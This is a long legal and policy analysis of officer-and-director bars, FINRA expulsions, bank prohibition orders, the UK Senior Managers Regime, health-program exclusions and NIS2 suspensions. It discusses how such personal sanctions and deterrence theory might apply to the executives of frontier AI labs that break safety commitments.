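The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lowered the test for a bar from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". A Senate report called the old standard "inordinately high" and said it had led courts to refuse bars even for egregious misconduct. The SEC later argued that the six factors no longer applied, but the Second Circuit rejected that argument in *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013). Brent Bankosky, a licensing executive at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, had bought options in four companies before Takeda was expected to announce deals with them, and made $63,000. He was not an officer or director and had no earlier violations, but he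 had given the SEC misleading testimony and still denied wrongdoing. The court upheld a ten-year bar.

The Second Circuit reasoned that anyone substantially unfit under the *Patel* factors must also be unfit under a lower standard. That is true, but it does not show who else the lower standard covers. The court left that question open with the phrase "whatever the contours of the new standard".

Courts still use the six factors, as the Second Circuit did in *SEC v. Rogas* in August 2026. Adam Rogas co-founded NS8, a private company that sold fraud-detection software to online merchants. He altered its bank statements every month for 30 months. In June 2020, an account that held $28,051 appeared to hold more than $62 million. NS8 raised about $149 million from investors during the 30 months and used more than $17.5 million of it to buy shares from Rogas. He had a whistleblower fired and kept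 forging statements after the SEC subpoenaed him. Rogas argued that a first offender should not receive a lifetime bar. The court disagreed because the trial judge had given good reasons to expect further misconduct.

One of the Second Circuit's reasons was Rogas's own account of his motives. At his plea hearing, he said he had wanted to give the company time to succeed and to support the jobs it had created. The court saw this as a belief that the end justifies the means, and thought it made another fraud more likely. The head of a lab who lied about testing to stay ahead of less careful rivals could face the same objection.

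### Are bars too rare?

The SEC complained that judges were too lenient under the old standard. Stephen Cutler, then its enforcement director, said in 2002 that the courts had "simply lost their way". He especially criticized the case of Farrell, a bank director who had been sent to prison for insider trading. The judge in the SEC's civil case permanently barred Farrell from leading banks and other financial institutions, but let him lead companies in other industries, reasoning that he was "a talented executive" who should be able to rebuild his life.

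Thirteen years after proposing the six factors, Barnard, in *Rule 10b-5 and the “Unfitness” Question*, urged courts to be more cautious with lifetime bars. Barnard knew of only two reported decisions in which a trial judge had refused to impose any bar when the SEC wanted one. Executives compare a lifetime bar to a death penalty, yet the SEC can obtain it in a civil case. Barnard argued that the agency should have to prove the violation, the unfitness and the need for a lifetime bar by "clear and convincing evidence", the intermediate standard that courts commonly require before a doctor or lawyer loses a license.

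Barnard's main objection to the *Patel* test was that judges cannot predict who will offend again. Of 155 people convicted of securities fraud in the late 1970s, 24.5% were later arrested for any offense, including common ones such as drunk driving. In a more recent study of federal offenders, the rate was 9.3% for fraud offenders with little or no criminal record. These figures exclude undetected fraud, and many of the offenders may have had no chance to run a company again. Even so, they give a judge little basis for identifying the few who will reoffend.

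But courts justify bars as protection against future harm, so they cannot ignore the future altogether. As a compromise, Barnard proposed nine factors based on past conduct, including the complexity of the scheme, the losses it caused, the use of company resources, concealment and credible remorse. In borderline cases, a court would ask whether a first offender had sought an opportunity to commit fraud or had merely taken one that came up. Some judges have used this list alongside the six original *Patel* factors, but most have used only the *Patel* factors.

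Barnard also proposed that people with lifetime bars be able to ask the court to lift them after a reasonable time, if they had repaid the victims and built up an exemplary record in business. The more serious the original misconduct, the harder it would be to get the bar lifted. Banking and brokerage law allow a barred person to apply for reinstatement, and UK law lets a court give permission to act, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such procedure.

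In *Unfit for Duty*, Jones (2014) puts more of the blame on the SEC, which seldom seeks bars against directors or senior executives of large companies. When Jones wrote, Countrywide, a mortgage lender, was the only very large financial firm whose leaders had been barred over the 2008 crisis. Jones argues that the SEC should investigate directors whenever a company collapses or commits a major fraud, and seek bars for gross neglect of duty. Companies and insurers often pay an executive's fines, but the executive must serve a bar personally. Jones would make time-limited bars the norm and reserve permanent ones for people who knowingly took part in a fraud, covered it up or profited from it.

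Jones gives the example of an earlier scandal at Enron. In 1987, auditors reported glaring problems at a small trading unit, Enron Oil, but the company's leaders let the managers responsible keep their jobs. Unauthorized trading at the unit then nearly bankrupted Enron. The authorities charged only mid-level managers, and Jones suggests that action against the people above them might have prevented the scandal that destroyed the company in 2001, though nobody can know whether it would have. The case shows how the SEC might prove scienter against a board, since the directors had received a specific warning. The quarterly whistleblower reports under SB 53 could provide similar evidence at an AI lab.

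Shuldman (2014), in *An Officer Walks into a Bar*, agrees that the current standard deters too little, and adds that courts apply it inconsistently to different kinds of misconduct. Shuldman's proposed replacement focuses on the risk of future misconduct, which Barnard thinks judges cannot estimate. Jones hopes to avoid this problem by having judges assess the defendant's character from the fraud itself and any remorse. But judges would still be predicting future behavior, and Jones offers little evidence that remorse in a courtroom reliably indicates how a defendant will later behave.

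If Barnard and Jones are both right, courts rarely refuse the SEC's requests for bars, and the SEC rarely makes those requests against powerful people. Lowering the legal standard again would then change little. The SEC's willingness to bring a case would matter more to the leaders of a frontier lab.

### What *Jarkesy* changed

In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a civil penalty. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 in an administrative proceeding and barred him from parts of the securities industry. The Court based its decision on the fine and did not rule on the bar. The SEC can therefore still try to impose an officer-and-director bar in its own proceedings, but it must go to federal court if it also wants to fine a defendant who contests the case.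 There, a jury can decide whether the defendant committed fraud, and the judge decides whether to impose a bar.

The immediate effect on officer-and-director bars is probably small. Barnard wrote in 2005 that the SEC preferred the administrative route, but Jones found in 2014 that the agency had rarely used it.

The reasoning in *Jarkesy* may matter more in the long run. The Court treated the fine as a punishment because it was meant to punish and deter, not to compensate victims. Courts have traditionally described bars as protective, and in *Rogas* the Second Circuit rejected the claim that the trial judge had imposed a lifetime bar as a punishment. But Jones and Shuldman want bars because they might deter. The more openly the SEC justified a bar as a warning to other executives, the stronger a defendant's argument for a jury would be. Britain's Court of Appeal could accept a deterrent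 purpose in *Westmid* without this complication because juries don't hear disqualification cases there.

### Which AI companies the bar covers

An SEC bar applies only to companies that must report to the SEC. These are mainly companies listed on an American stock exchange, companies that have sold securities in a registered public offering, and some large unlisted companies with many shareholders. Fraud at a private company can lead to a bar, as it did for Holmes and Rogas, but the bar does not remove anyone from a company that stays private.

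Two of the leading labs came within this limit only in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November.

| Lab | Reporting company | Effect if a court barred the lab's leader in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | The chief executive would have to leave the post and the board |
| xAI | SpaceX | The chief executive of SpaceX would have to leave the post and the board |
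| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | The head of the lab would have to leave if the job counts as an officer's post at Alphabet |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | The same test would apply to the head of the division |
| Microsoft's AI division | Microsoft | The same test would apply to the head of the division |
| OpenAI | None, with a listing expected in 2027 | The chief executive could stay until OpenAI became a reporting company |

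Five of the six executives who signed the White House accord in September now help run reporting companies; the exception is Greg Brockman of OpenAI. A bar could still affect OpenAI before its listing, because the company could not go public with a barred person as its chief executive or on its board. Investors who wanted to sell their shares on the stock market would have a strong reason to demand that person's replacement.

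Under SEC rules, an officer is someone who makes policy for the company, such as a vice president in charge of a principal division. The head of a subsidiary also counts if that person makes policy for the parent company. A barred person can still hold other jobs. Jones points out that Martha Stewart continued to work for the public company she had founded while under a five-year bar. UK disqualification rules out more jobs, but neither penalty by itself takes away a founder's shares. A founder under an SEC bar who held a majority of the votes could therefore still choose the directors who ran the lab.

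A barred executive could also start a new private lab. Jones cites the freedom to work at private companies as a reason a bar is not too harsh. For AI, that freedom seriously weakens the bar, since OpenAI and Anthropic both became frontier labs while private.

### Turning a broken promise into investor fraud

A lab can break a safety commitment without deceiving investors. To obtain a bar, the SEC would first have to prove that the executive made a false or misleading statement, or took part in another deception, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It would also have to prove scienter and that the deception concerned something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

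A promise is hard to prove false, because a company that makes one sincerely and later changes its mind has not lied. The SEC would have a better case if the executive had never meant to keep the promise, or had later falsely claimed that the company was keeping it. Saying nothing is often safe, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence violates the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes another of the company's statements misleading. Courts also dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "safety is our top priority", because reasonable investors do not rely on them.

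Suppose again that a chief executive skips the promised biological-weapons test, this time at a lab listed in the United States. The annual report states that the lab completes this test before every release, and the chief executive signs it knowing that the latest model was released without the test. The SEC could allege a false statement made with scienter. It might struggle most to show that the test mattered to investors. The agency could cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and government action, while the defense could reply that investors were eager for an early release. If the chief executive also sold shares before the omission became public, the case would look much more like Patel's.

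If the lab had openly dropped its commitment before the release, as SB 53 allows, investors would have known the truth and the SEC would have had no fraud to prove, however dangerous the model was. A lab could also reduce its exposure by describing its tests less precisely. Punishing false statements about safety tests without requiring the tests themselves therefore gives companies a reason to promise less.

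Another problem with the *Patel* factors is that they measure how egregious the securities violation was, not how much danger the public faced. The danger can still count if it is closely connected with the fraud, as the deception of the FDA was. But a false statement that cost investors very little could look minor even if the untested model had put thousands of lives at risk. Barnard asks why an executive who breaks securities law should be considered more unfit than one who breaks health and safety law, and observes that Congress apparently believes this. In the UK, by contrast, a court can consider a company's breach of any legal requirement.

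### How FINRA bars people and expels firms

FINRA is a private nonprofit, supervised by the SEC, that regulates American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers. It can bar individuals and expel firms. Rule 8311 forbids member firms to employ a person under a full FINRA bar, even as a clerk. An expelled firm loses its FINRA membership and generally can no longer do business with the public. An employee of an expelled firm can usually move to another firm, unless a regulator has found that the employee's conduct was a cause of the expulsion.

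Under the Securities Exchange Act, certain events automatically keep a person out of the brokerage industry, without FINRA having to decide whether the person is unfit. These events, which lead to "statutory disqualification", include a bar by the SEC or FINRA from the brokerage business, a court injunction against securities violations, and any felony conviction in the previous ten years, even one unrelated to finance. The list makes the consequences of a conviction more predictable than the six *Patel* factors do.

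A disqualified person can return only if a FINRA member firm applies on their behalf. The firm must show that the person's return would not create an unreasonable risk for investors or the market, and it usually has to propose a plan for close supervision. FINRA's staff can approve some applications. If they recommend a refusal, the firm can ask for a hearing, and FINRA's appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council, decides. If FINRA refuses, the firm can appeal to the SEC. In the UK, by contrast, no company has to vouch for a disqualified director who wants to return. Requiring a sponsor would be useful in AI because it would make another company answerable for supervising the person.

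### Bars for refusing to answer

FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, so it relies on Rule 8210, which requires brokers and firms to hand over documents and testify when its investigators ask. The duty generally continues for two years after a broker leaves the industry. FINRA's guidelines make a bar the standard sanction for someone who does not respond at all. In a fast-track case, FINRA can suspend the person 21 days after giving notice. The suspension automatically becomes a bar if the person has not asked to end it within three months of the notice.

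FINRA can therefore bar a person without proving the misconduct it was investigating. A comparable rule for AI would be valuable because a lab holds nearly all the evidence about its own testing. If California had this power in its case against OpenAI, an executive who withheld records could be barred from the industry even if the state could not prove that the lab had broken its safety commitments.

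But a government agency could not simply copy the rule. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give testimony that could incriminate them, and in *Spevack v. Klein* (1967) the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not disbar a lawyer for relying on that protection. FINRA avoids the problem because courts have generally held that it is a private body to which the amendment does not apply. A government AI regulator could still demand a company's records, since companies have no such privilege, but it would have much less freedom than FINRA to bar an executive for refusing to testify.

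### Following brokers from expelled firms

After an expulsion, a group of brokers may move together to a new firm and continue the same habits there. Two FINRA rules address this without barring anyone. Under one of them, Rule 3170, known as the taping rule, a firm must record its brokers' calls with customers for three years if too many of its brokers recently worked at firms that regulators expelled for abusive sales practices. The threshold is 40% at a firm with five to nine brokers and 20% at a firm with 20 or more. A firm that crosses the threshold for the first time can avoid the requirement by reducing its staff within 30 days.

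Rule 4111, in force since 2022, applies to firms with a much worse record than others of similar size. One of its measures is the number of brokers who came from expelled firms. FINRA can require a restricted firm to deposit money that it cannot withdraw without FINRA's consent, so that some remains to pay customers who win claims against the firm. The rule makes it more expensive to hire people from an expelled firm, while allowing the innocent ones to keep working. A regulator that closed an AI lab would face the same problem of staff moving to other firms, because rivals would compete to hire them. The regulator could respond with extra audits of any lab that took on a large part of the old safety or management team.

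### The Alpine case

Expulsion can put a firm out of business before a government official has reviewed the decision. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, challenged this arrangement in court. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them improper fees. The panel ordered the firm to stop the misconduct and ordered its expulsion. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, but not the order to stop. In 2023, FINRA accused the firm of violating that order and began an expedited case to expel it immediately.

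Alpine sued, arguing that Congress cannot give a private organization so much power without government supervision. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that Alpine would probably win on this point. An expelled firm could appeal to the SEC, but the appeal would not automatically delay the expulsion, and the firm might be out of business before the SEC decided. The court let FINRA's expedited case continue but prohibited FINRA from using it to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

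The ruling is preliminary and concerns the expedited expulsion of a firm, so it does not decide whether FINRA may bar an individual before the SEC has reviewed the case. But it would hinder any plan for AI labs to police each other through a private body with the legal power to shut a member down. A government agency would probably have to review an expulsion before it took effect, and the lab could keep releasing models in the meantime. A public regulator would avoid this problem but would be subject to Fifth Amendment limits that do not apply to FINRA.

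### Why registration matters

FINRA can exclude people because membership is compulsory. The Exchange Act makes it illegal for most firms to deal in securities for customers without registering with the SEC and joining FINRA. Individual brokers must also register and pass exams. To hire a broker, a firm must file an application that includes the person's disciplinary history, so a bar normally comes to light before the person starts work. FINRA therefore does not need to search every firm for barred brokers, but it has little control over those who move into businesses outside its jurisdiction.

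No US regulator has comparable control over who can work in AI. A company does not need a license to train a frontier model in the United States, and its chief executive and head of safety do not have to register with anyone. New York's register under the RAISE Act will list companies, not individuals, and the state will not be able to punish a developer by removing it from the register. A voluntary association of labs would have even less power, because a lab expelled for breaking a safety commitment could keep training models with the same people in charge.

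## Bars in banking, health care and cybersecurity

The SEC can bar an executive only for fraud. Regulators of banks, health-care companies and essential infrastructure can also remove people for running an organization unsafely or failing to supervise it. The four regimes below differ most in how much personal fault the authorities must prove.

| | US bank prohibition | UK Senior Managers Regime | US health-program exclusion | EU cybersecurity suspension |
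|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Misconduct, a harmful effect or personal gain, and culpability | The person is not "fit and proper" | Usually a conviction, such as a misdemeanor related to fraud | The company missed a final deadline to fix its failings |
| State of mind | Dishonesty, or willful or continuing disregard for safety | None if the person is incompetent | None beyond what the conviction required | None |
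| Scope | All insured banks | One role, or up to all regulated financial work | All federal health programs | Management of that company |
| Length | Until a regulator lifts it | Usually until the regulator lifts it | Normally three years for a misdemeanor | Until the company complies |
| Example | John Stumpf of Wells Fargo | Jes Staley of Barclays | Three Purdue Frederick executives | None known |

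### American banks

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), federal regulators can remove someone from a bank and prohibit that person from working at any other insured bank. The power covers directors, officers, employees, controlling shareholders and some contractors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, sets out the test for its staff in the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022). The agency must prove three things on the ordinary civil standard:

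- misconduct, which can be a breach of law, a breach of a written agreement between the bank and its regulator, an "unsafe or unsound" practice, or a breach of fiduciary duty
- an effect, which can be actual or probable damage to the bank, prejudice to its depositors, or a benefit to the individual
- culpability, which means personal dishonesty or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness

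Two kinds of misconduct on this list have no equivalent in the laws on frontier AI. A banker can be barred from banking for breaking a promise the bank made to its regulator, even if no statute required the promise. A banker can also be barred for an unsafe or unsound practice that breaks no specific rule, so regulators don't have to predict every dangerous decision in advance.

Willful disregard means deliberately going ahead despite knowing of abnormal risks. Continuing disregard means going ahead repeatedly or over a long period when the risks are obvious. The FDIC compares the standard to recklessness, so it covers people who never lied but not those who were merely careless. FDIC staff look at what the person did and knew, because a job title alone proves little. They also consider whether the person ignored warnings from outside auditors or regulators.

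The rule is stricter for some money-laundering crimes. The FDIC can remove a director or officer who knows that a colleague has committed one and does nothing about it, without having to prove effect or culpability.

A prohibition order also restricts more than a UK disqualification or an SEC bar does. The person may not take part in the affairs of any insured bank, vote shares in one or vote for its directors, so a founder under such an order could not keep control of the bank by choosing a friendly board. The order has no end date, but the person can ask the regulators for permission to cast a particular vote or take a particular job, or for a complete release. They must show that they are fit and that their return would not endanger a bank or erode public confidence; arguing that the original order was a mistake is not enough.

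In extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank, the regulator can suspend someone before the hearing, which British courts cannot do to company directors.

The best-known recent order followed the scandal at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020, its former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. The regulator accused senior executives of failing to stop the practice, not of opening false accounts themselves.

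Having to prove an effect can still cause a regulator trouble. The FDIC barred Harry Calcutt, who had run a bank in Michigan, over its handling of loans to a group of struggling family businesses. An appeals court found that the agency had made legal errors about which losses his conduct had caused, but upheld the bar anyway. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the agency itself had to reconsider the case. Causation would be even harder to prove for a skipped safety test that had not yet led to any harm, although the bank statute does accept probable damage. The statute also requires the damage to fall on the bank or its depositors, unless the individual gained from the misconduct, so an AI law that copied this test would need to count harm to the public.

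### The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, run the regime together.

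A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive, chair or chief risk officer. It must file a statement of responsibilities with the application, listing the parts of the business the person will answer for. Banks must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that none is left without a manager. The firm itself checks less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm, and must certify every year that they are fit to do those jobs.

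The statement matters most when something goes wrong. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if three conditions hold:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it

The regulator has to prove that the manager's precautions were inadequate, but not that the manager intended the breach or knew about it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before it took effect. Slabe's proposed crime for AI companies would shift the burden of proof to the company in much the same way.

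Failing to take reasonable steps can lead to a fine, public censure or a temporary suspension of the person's approval. A longer removal requires a prohibition order, which the FCA or PRA can impose on anyone who is not "fit and proper". They judge fitness by honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. An order can cover a single role or every regulated activity. It usually has no fixed end, but the person can apply to have it lifted. Breaking an order is a crime. Someone who contests an order can take the case to an independent tribunal before it takes effect.

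Regulators have treated poor oversight differently from dishonesty. In April 2018, TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customer records to a new computer system that was not ready, and many customers could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready for the move, but did not ban him. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines. Abarca's mistake closely resembles launching an AI model on someone else's assurance that the tests were complete.

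In 2023, the FCA decided to fine Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in financial services. In 2019, he had approved a letter from the bank to the FCA that gave a misleading account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025, the tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to about £1.1 million. The finding against Staley was that he lacked integrity, not that he had run the bank badly.

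Parliament also made it a crime for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, punishable by up to seven years in prison. No prosecutions are publicly known.

In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators proposed making the regime lighter, with the eventual aim of halving its cost to firms. The regulators planned to finalize the first changes by mid-2026, including one that would give a temporary replacement more time in a senior job before needing approval. The Treasury proposed legislation to reduce the number of jobs that need prior approval and to take the certification rules out of statute, so that the regulators could design simpler ones. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps and the power to ban people, but they would reduce the use of prior approval, which lets a regulator reject an unsuitable manager before any harm occurs.

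### Exclusion from American health programs

The US Department of Health and Human Services can exclude a person from Medicare, Medicaid and every other federal health program. The programs then do not pay for anything the person supplies, including management work. This makes an excluded executive very hard to employ at a drug company that depends on patients with federal coverage.

The leading case arose from the Purdue Frederick Company's fraudulent promotion of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers (Holland & Knight, *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion*, 2012). Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2010), a summary of the first court ruling, reports that the drug brought in about $2.8 billion between 1995 and 2001 and that the company later paid about $600 million in sanctions.

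Prosecutors also charged three of its officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell. All three denied taking part in the fraud or knowing about it. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding of a drug under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in *Dotterweich* and *Park*. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the misbranding and had failed to do so for more than five years. Together they gave up $34.5 million.

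The department then excluded them, at first for 20 years and later for 12. The statute allows exclusion for a misdemeanor "relating to fraud", and the officers argued that theirs did not qualify because they had not been convicted of fraud. A federal appeals court rejected this argument two to one in July 2012, according to BioCentury's *Appeals court upholds HHS's exclusion of former Purdue execs* (2012). The court held that the department may exclude someone "if the conduct underlying the conviction is factually related to fraud", as quoted by Mondaq. The company's fraud was therefore enough to exclude the officers, even though their own guilt was based on their positions.

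The officers had more success challenging the length of the exclusion. Fleder (2012), in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*, reports that the court called the 12 years "arbitrary and capricious" and sent the case back. The law firm Mintz (2012) still counted the ruling as a victory for the government. The department had only failed to explain why this exclusion was so much longer than those in similar cases, and could try again with better reasons.

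A different part of the statute lets the department exclude a convicted company's officers and managing employees solely because of their positions, even if they have no convictions themselves. In 2011, after a subsidiary of the drugmaker Forest Laboratories had pleaded guilty, the department told Forest's chief executive, Howard Solomon, that it intended to exclude him, although he faced no charges. The department dropped the plan within months.

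Exclusion thus requires less proof of personal fault than the bank and Senior Managers regimes, but it requires an earlier conviction. No equivalent offense exists for the officers of an AI lab that breaks its safety framework. Also, if the Purdue officers' company had sold a dangerous drug without deceiving anyone, their misdemeanor would not have been related to fraud.

### Suspending chief executives under NIS2

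NIS2, a European Union cybersecurity directive adopted in December 2022, covers companies in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health care. It takes effect through national laws and divides companies into "essential" and "important" entities, broadly according to sector and size. *Das neue BSIG 2025 bringt neue Cybersicherheitspflichten für unzählige Branchen* (Schreiber, 2026) reports that Germany's law now covers about 30,000 organizations, compared with about 1,200 registered operators of critical infrastructure before.

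The directive's text, which EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, publishes, lets a national authority remove the chief executive of an essential entity only after a series of steps:

1. The authority finds a failing and responds with a warning, a binding instruction or an order to comply.
2. If that proves ineffective, it sets a deadline for the company to fix the problem.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can ask a court or other competent body to bar the chief executive or legal representative temporarily from managing that company.
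4. The bar ends once the company has done what the authority required.

The executive is entitled to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The article does not require proof that the executive was personally at fault, though authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. According to the preamble, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the power is meant to make enforcement more effective and dissuasive, but the bar is a last resort because of its severity.

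This makes the bar a way to force compliance, while the other three regimes mainly respond to what a person has already done. A chief executive suspended over a vulnerability can return to work by having it fixed. That is useful for a continuing failure, such as weak protection against model theft. It is much less useful once a lab has released a model without a promised test, because the lab could end the suspension by running the test late. The executive could also move to another company, since the bar covers only one.

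Member states have adopted the power in different forms. The Italian decree, reproduced by Unionalimentari (2025), an association of Italian food companies, lets the national cybersecurity authority impose the suspension itself and extends the power to important entities and to members of their boards. In Finland, whose law took effect in April 2025, the authorities can bar people from the top management of essential entities for up to five years, according to Lång, Linner and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The Finnish bar applies to managers who have failed in their own duties, so it is closer to an ordinary disqualification than to the directive's suspension.

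Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2025) found that six of the 18 countries it surveyed could also fine members of management bodies for neglecting their duties.

No chief executive is publicly known to have been suspended under NIS2. The *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026), from the compliance-software company Legiscope, had not found adequate official evidence of any company fine by 28 September. It covers only six countries and cannot include confidential cases. The national laws implementing NIS2 are also very new. States were supposed to adopt them by October 2024, but the Dutch law took effect only in August 2026, and Austria's was due to follow in October. In July 2026, the European Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court for failing to report that they had fully adopted the directive. The absence of known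 cases is therefore weak evidence of whether authorities will use the power to suspend executives.

The Commission has proposed applying the bar to fewer companies. A company in a highly critical sector generally counts as essential if it has at least 250 employees, or more than €50 million in turnover and €43 million in assets. According to Schreiber, a January 2026 proposal would raise these thresholds to 750 employees, or €150 million in turnover and €129 million in assets. The change would matter little to frontier labs because of their size.

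A greater obstacle is that the directive's list of sectors includes cloud computing and data centers but not AI development. Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses that it covers. A lab that only sells access to its models might also count as a cloud provider. Even then, its duties would concern the security of its networks and systems, not testing whether a model could help with biological weapons.

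### Which of these conditions exist in AI

Authorities can withhold the charter and deposit insurance that an American bank needs, the authorization that a British financial firm needs, and the Medicare and Medicaid payments that a drug company needs. A bar can exist without a general license, as it does under NIS2, though NIS2 authorities can also suspend a company's certification or authorization where it has one.

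Frontier labs need no such license in the United States, the UK or the EU. They do sell to governments, and US agencies can debar contractors and individual executives from federal contracts. But a lab with mostly private customers could survive debarment far more easily than a drugmaker could survive losing Medicare. The Commission's power to recall a model could hurt a lab more than debarment would, but that power does not depend on who runs the lab.

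All four regimes can connect a failure to a particular person, but only the Senior Managers Regime requires a written list of responsibilities in advance. American bank regulators reconstruct each person's role after a failure. The Purdue officers admitted that they had the necessary authority, and NIS2 requires states to ensure that a company's representatives have the power to make it comply.

Labs have begun to assign such roles voluntarily. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its safety framework, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to allocate responsibility for severe risks among their managers. The White House accord calls for a board committee. None of these arrangements lets a regulator influence who fills the role or remove that person.

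Regular inspection is the condition that AI law comes closest to meeting, at least in Europe. American bank examiners visit banks and read their files. Under NIS2, authorities can carry out random checks, order independent security audits and scan an essential entity's systems even if nothing has gone wrong. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from labs and evaluate their models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. These powers are narrower than a bank examiner's, because the Commission normally has to ask for documents first and can evaluate a model only if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk.

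California has no comparable program of routine inspections under SB 53, and its attorney general investigated OpenAI's testing only after the attack on Hugging Face. A bank examiner could have asked to see the records before any attack.

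## What deterrence theory predicts about bars and fines

Regular inspection makes it more likely that a breach will come to light. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, that likelihood matters as much as the size of the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. Becker wrote the value a person expects from an offense as

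EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, including any psychological reward, f is the penalty expressed in money, p is the probability of receiving it, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone neutral about risk, this means the penalty deters if p × f is greater than the gain. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 deters people who would gain less than $10,000.

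The formula applies to any penalty that has a money equivalent, and Becker's list of punishments includes restrictions on occupation. For a personal bar, f is the amount an executive would pay to keep the right to hold office. That amount reflects status and influence as well as salary.

If people are neutral about risk or dislike it, a government can save on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly. A regulator could not take this approach far with bars, because even a lifetime bar takes away no more than the rest of a career. Once the bar lasts for life, the regulator can add deterrence only by catching a larger share of offenders.

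Attitudes to risk also affect whether more certain or more severe punishment deters better. People who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty than to an equal percentage increase in its probability, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the increase in probability. Becker cited American data on seven serious crimes in which probability usually had the larger effect, but evidence about crimes such as robbery and car theft may not apply to chief executives.

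Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, doubt that people usually weigh costs and benefits. Drawing on psychology research, they argue that most decisions are quick and intuitive, and that people want to think of themselves as ethical. Someone who would profit from breaking a rule can usually find an excuse, unless the rule is prominent in their mind at that moment. Misconduct inside organizations is easy to excuse because the victims are distant, many people share the responsibility, and colleagues may regard the violation as justified. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that individuals need to face a substantial probability of punishment, and that companies must not profit from the offense. On this view, a bar could work partly by making executives think of a safety commitment as a personal obligation, but not if almost nobody is barred.

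### When a company fine is enough

A fine on the company affects an executive only indirectly, through shares, bonuses or the risk of dismissal, but sometimes that is enough. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that a company that has to pay for all the harm its employees cause has good reason to discipline them itself. If it can penalize an employee by as much as the harm costs, the employee will be suitably careful, and the state gains nothing by adding its own punishment. A law-and-economics reference chapter at FindLaw similarly argues that it matters little whether the company or the employee is liable when both can pay and can bargain easily.

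This reasoning fails when employees have too little to lose. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% with $2,000 worth of effort, which saves society $15,000 on average. But the company's harshest punishment is to withhold a wage of about $32,000. Reducing the risk of losing that wage by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee doesn't make the effort. If the state can also take $100,000 of the employee's savings, the same reduction in risk is worth about $4,000, and the employee makes the effort.

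Polinsky and Shavell point out that dismissal may be a weak threat because the employee can find another job. A personal bar prevents the employee from taking a similar job elsewhere. They are also concerned that employees cannot pay for the harm they cause, which is true even of rich executives if the harm is large enough. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could cost far more than any founder owns.

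Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, asked the opposite question: why punish companies when people commit the misconduct? Their reasons are again that individuals often cannot pay, and that a company can often monitor its staff more cheaply than the state can. But a company that is liable for everything it finds may prefer not to look, since better monitoring exposes it to more fines. Their solution is a high fine that the company can reduce by monitoring its staff and reporting what it discovers. Even a company that did everything required would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that misconduct would be unprofitable on average.

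Both analyses mostly assume that companies try to maximize profits. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability, so individuals may need separate incentives.

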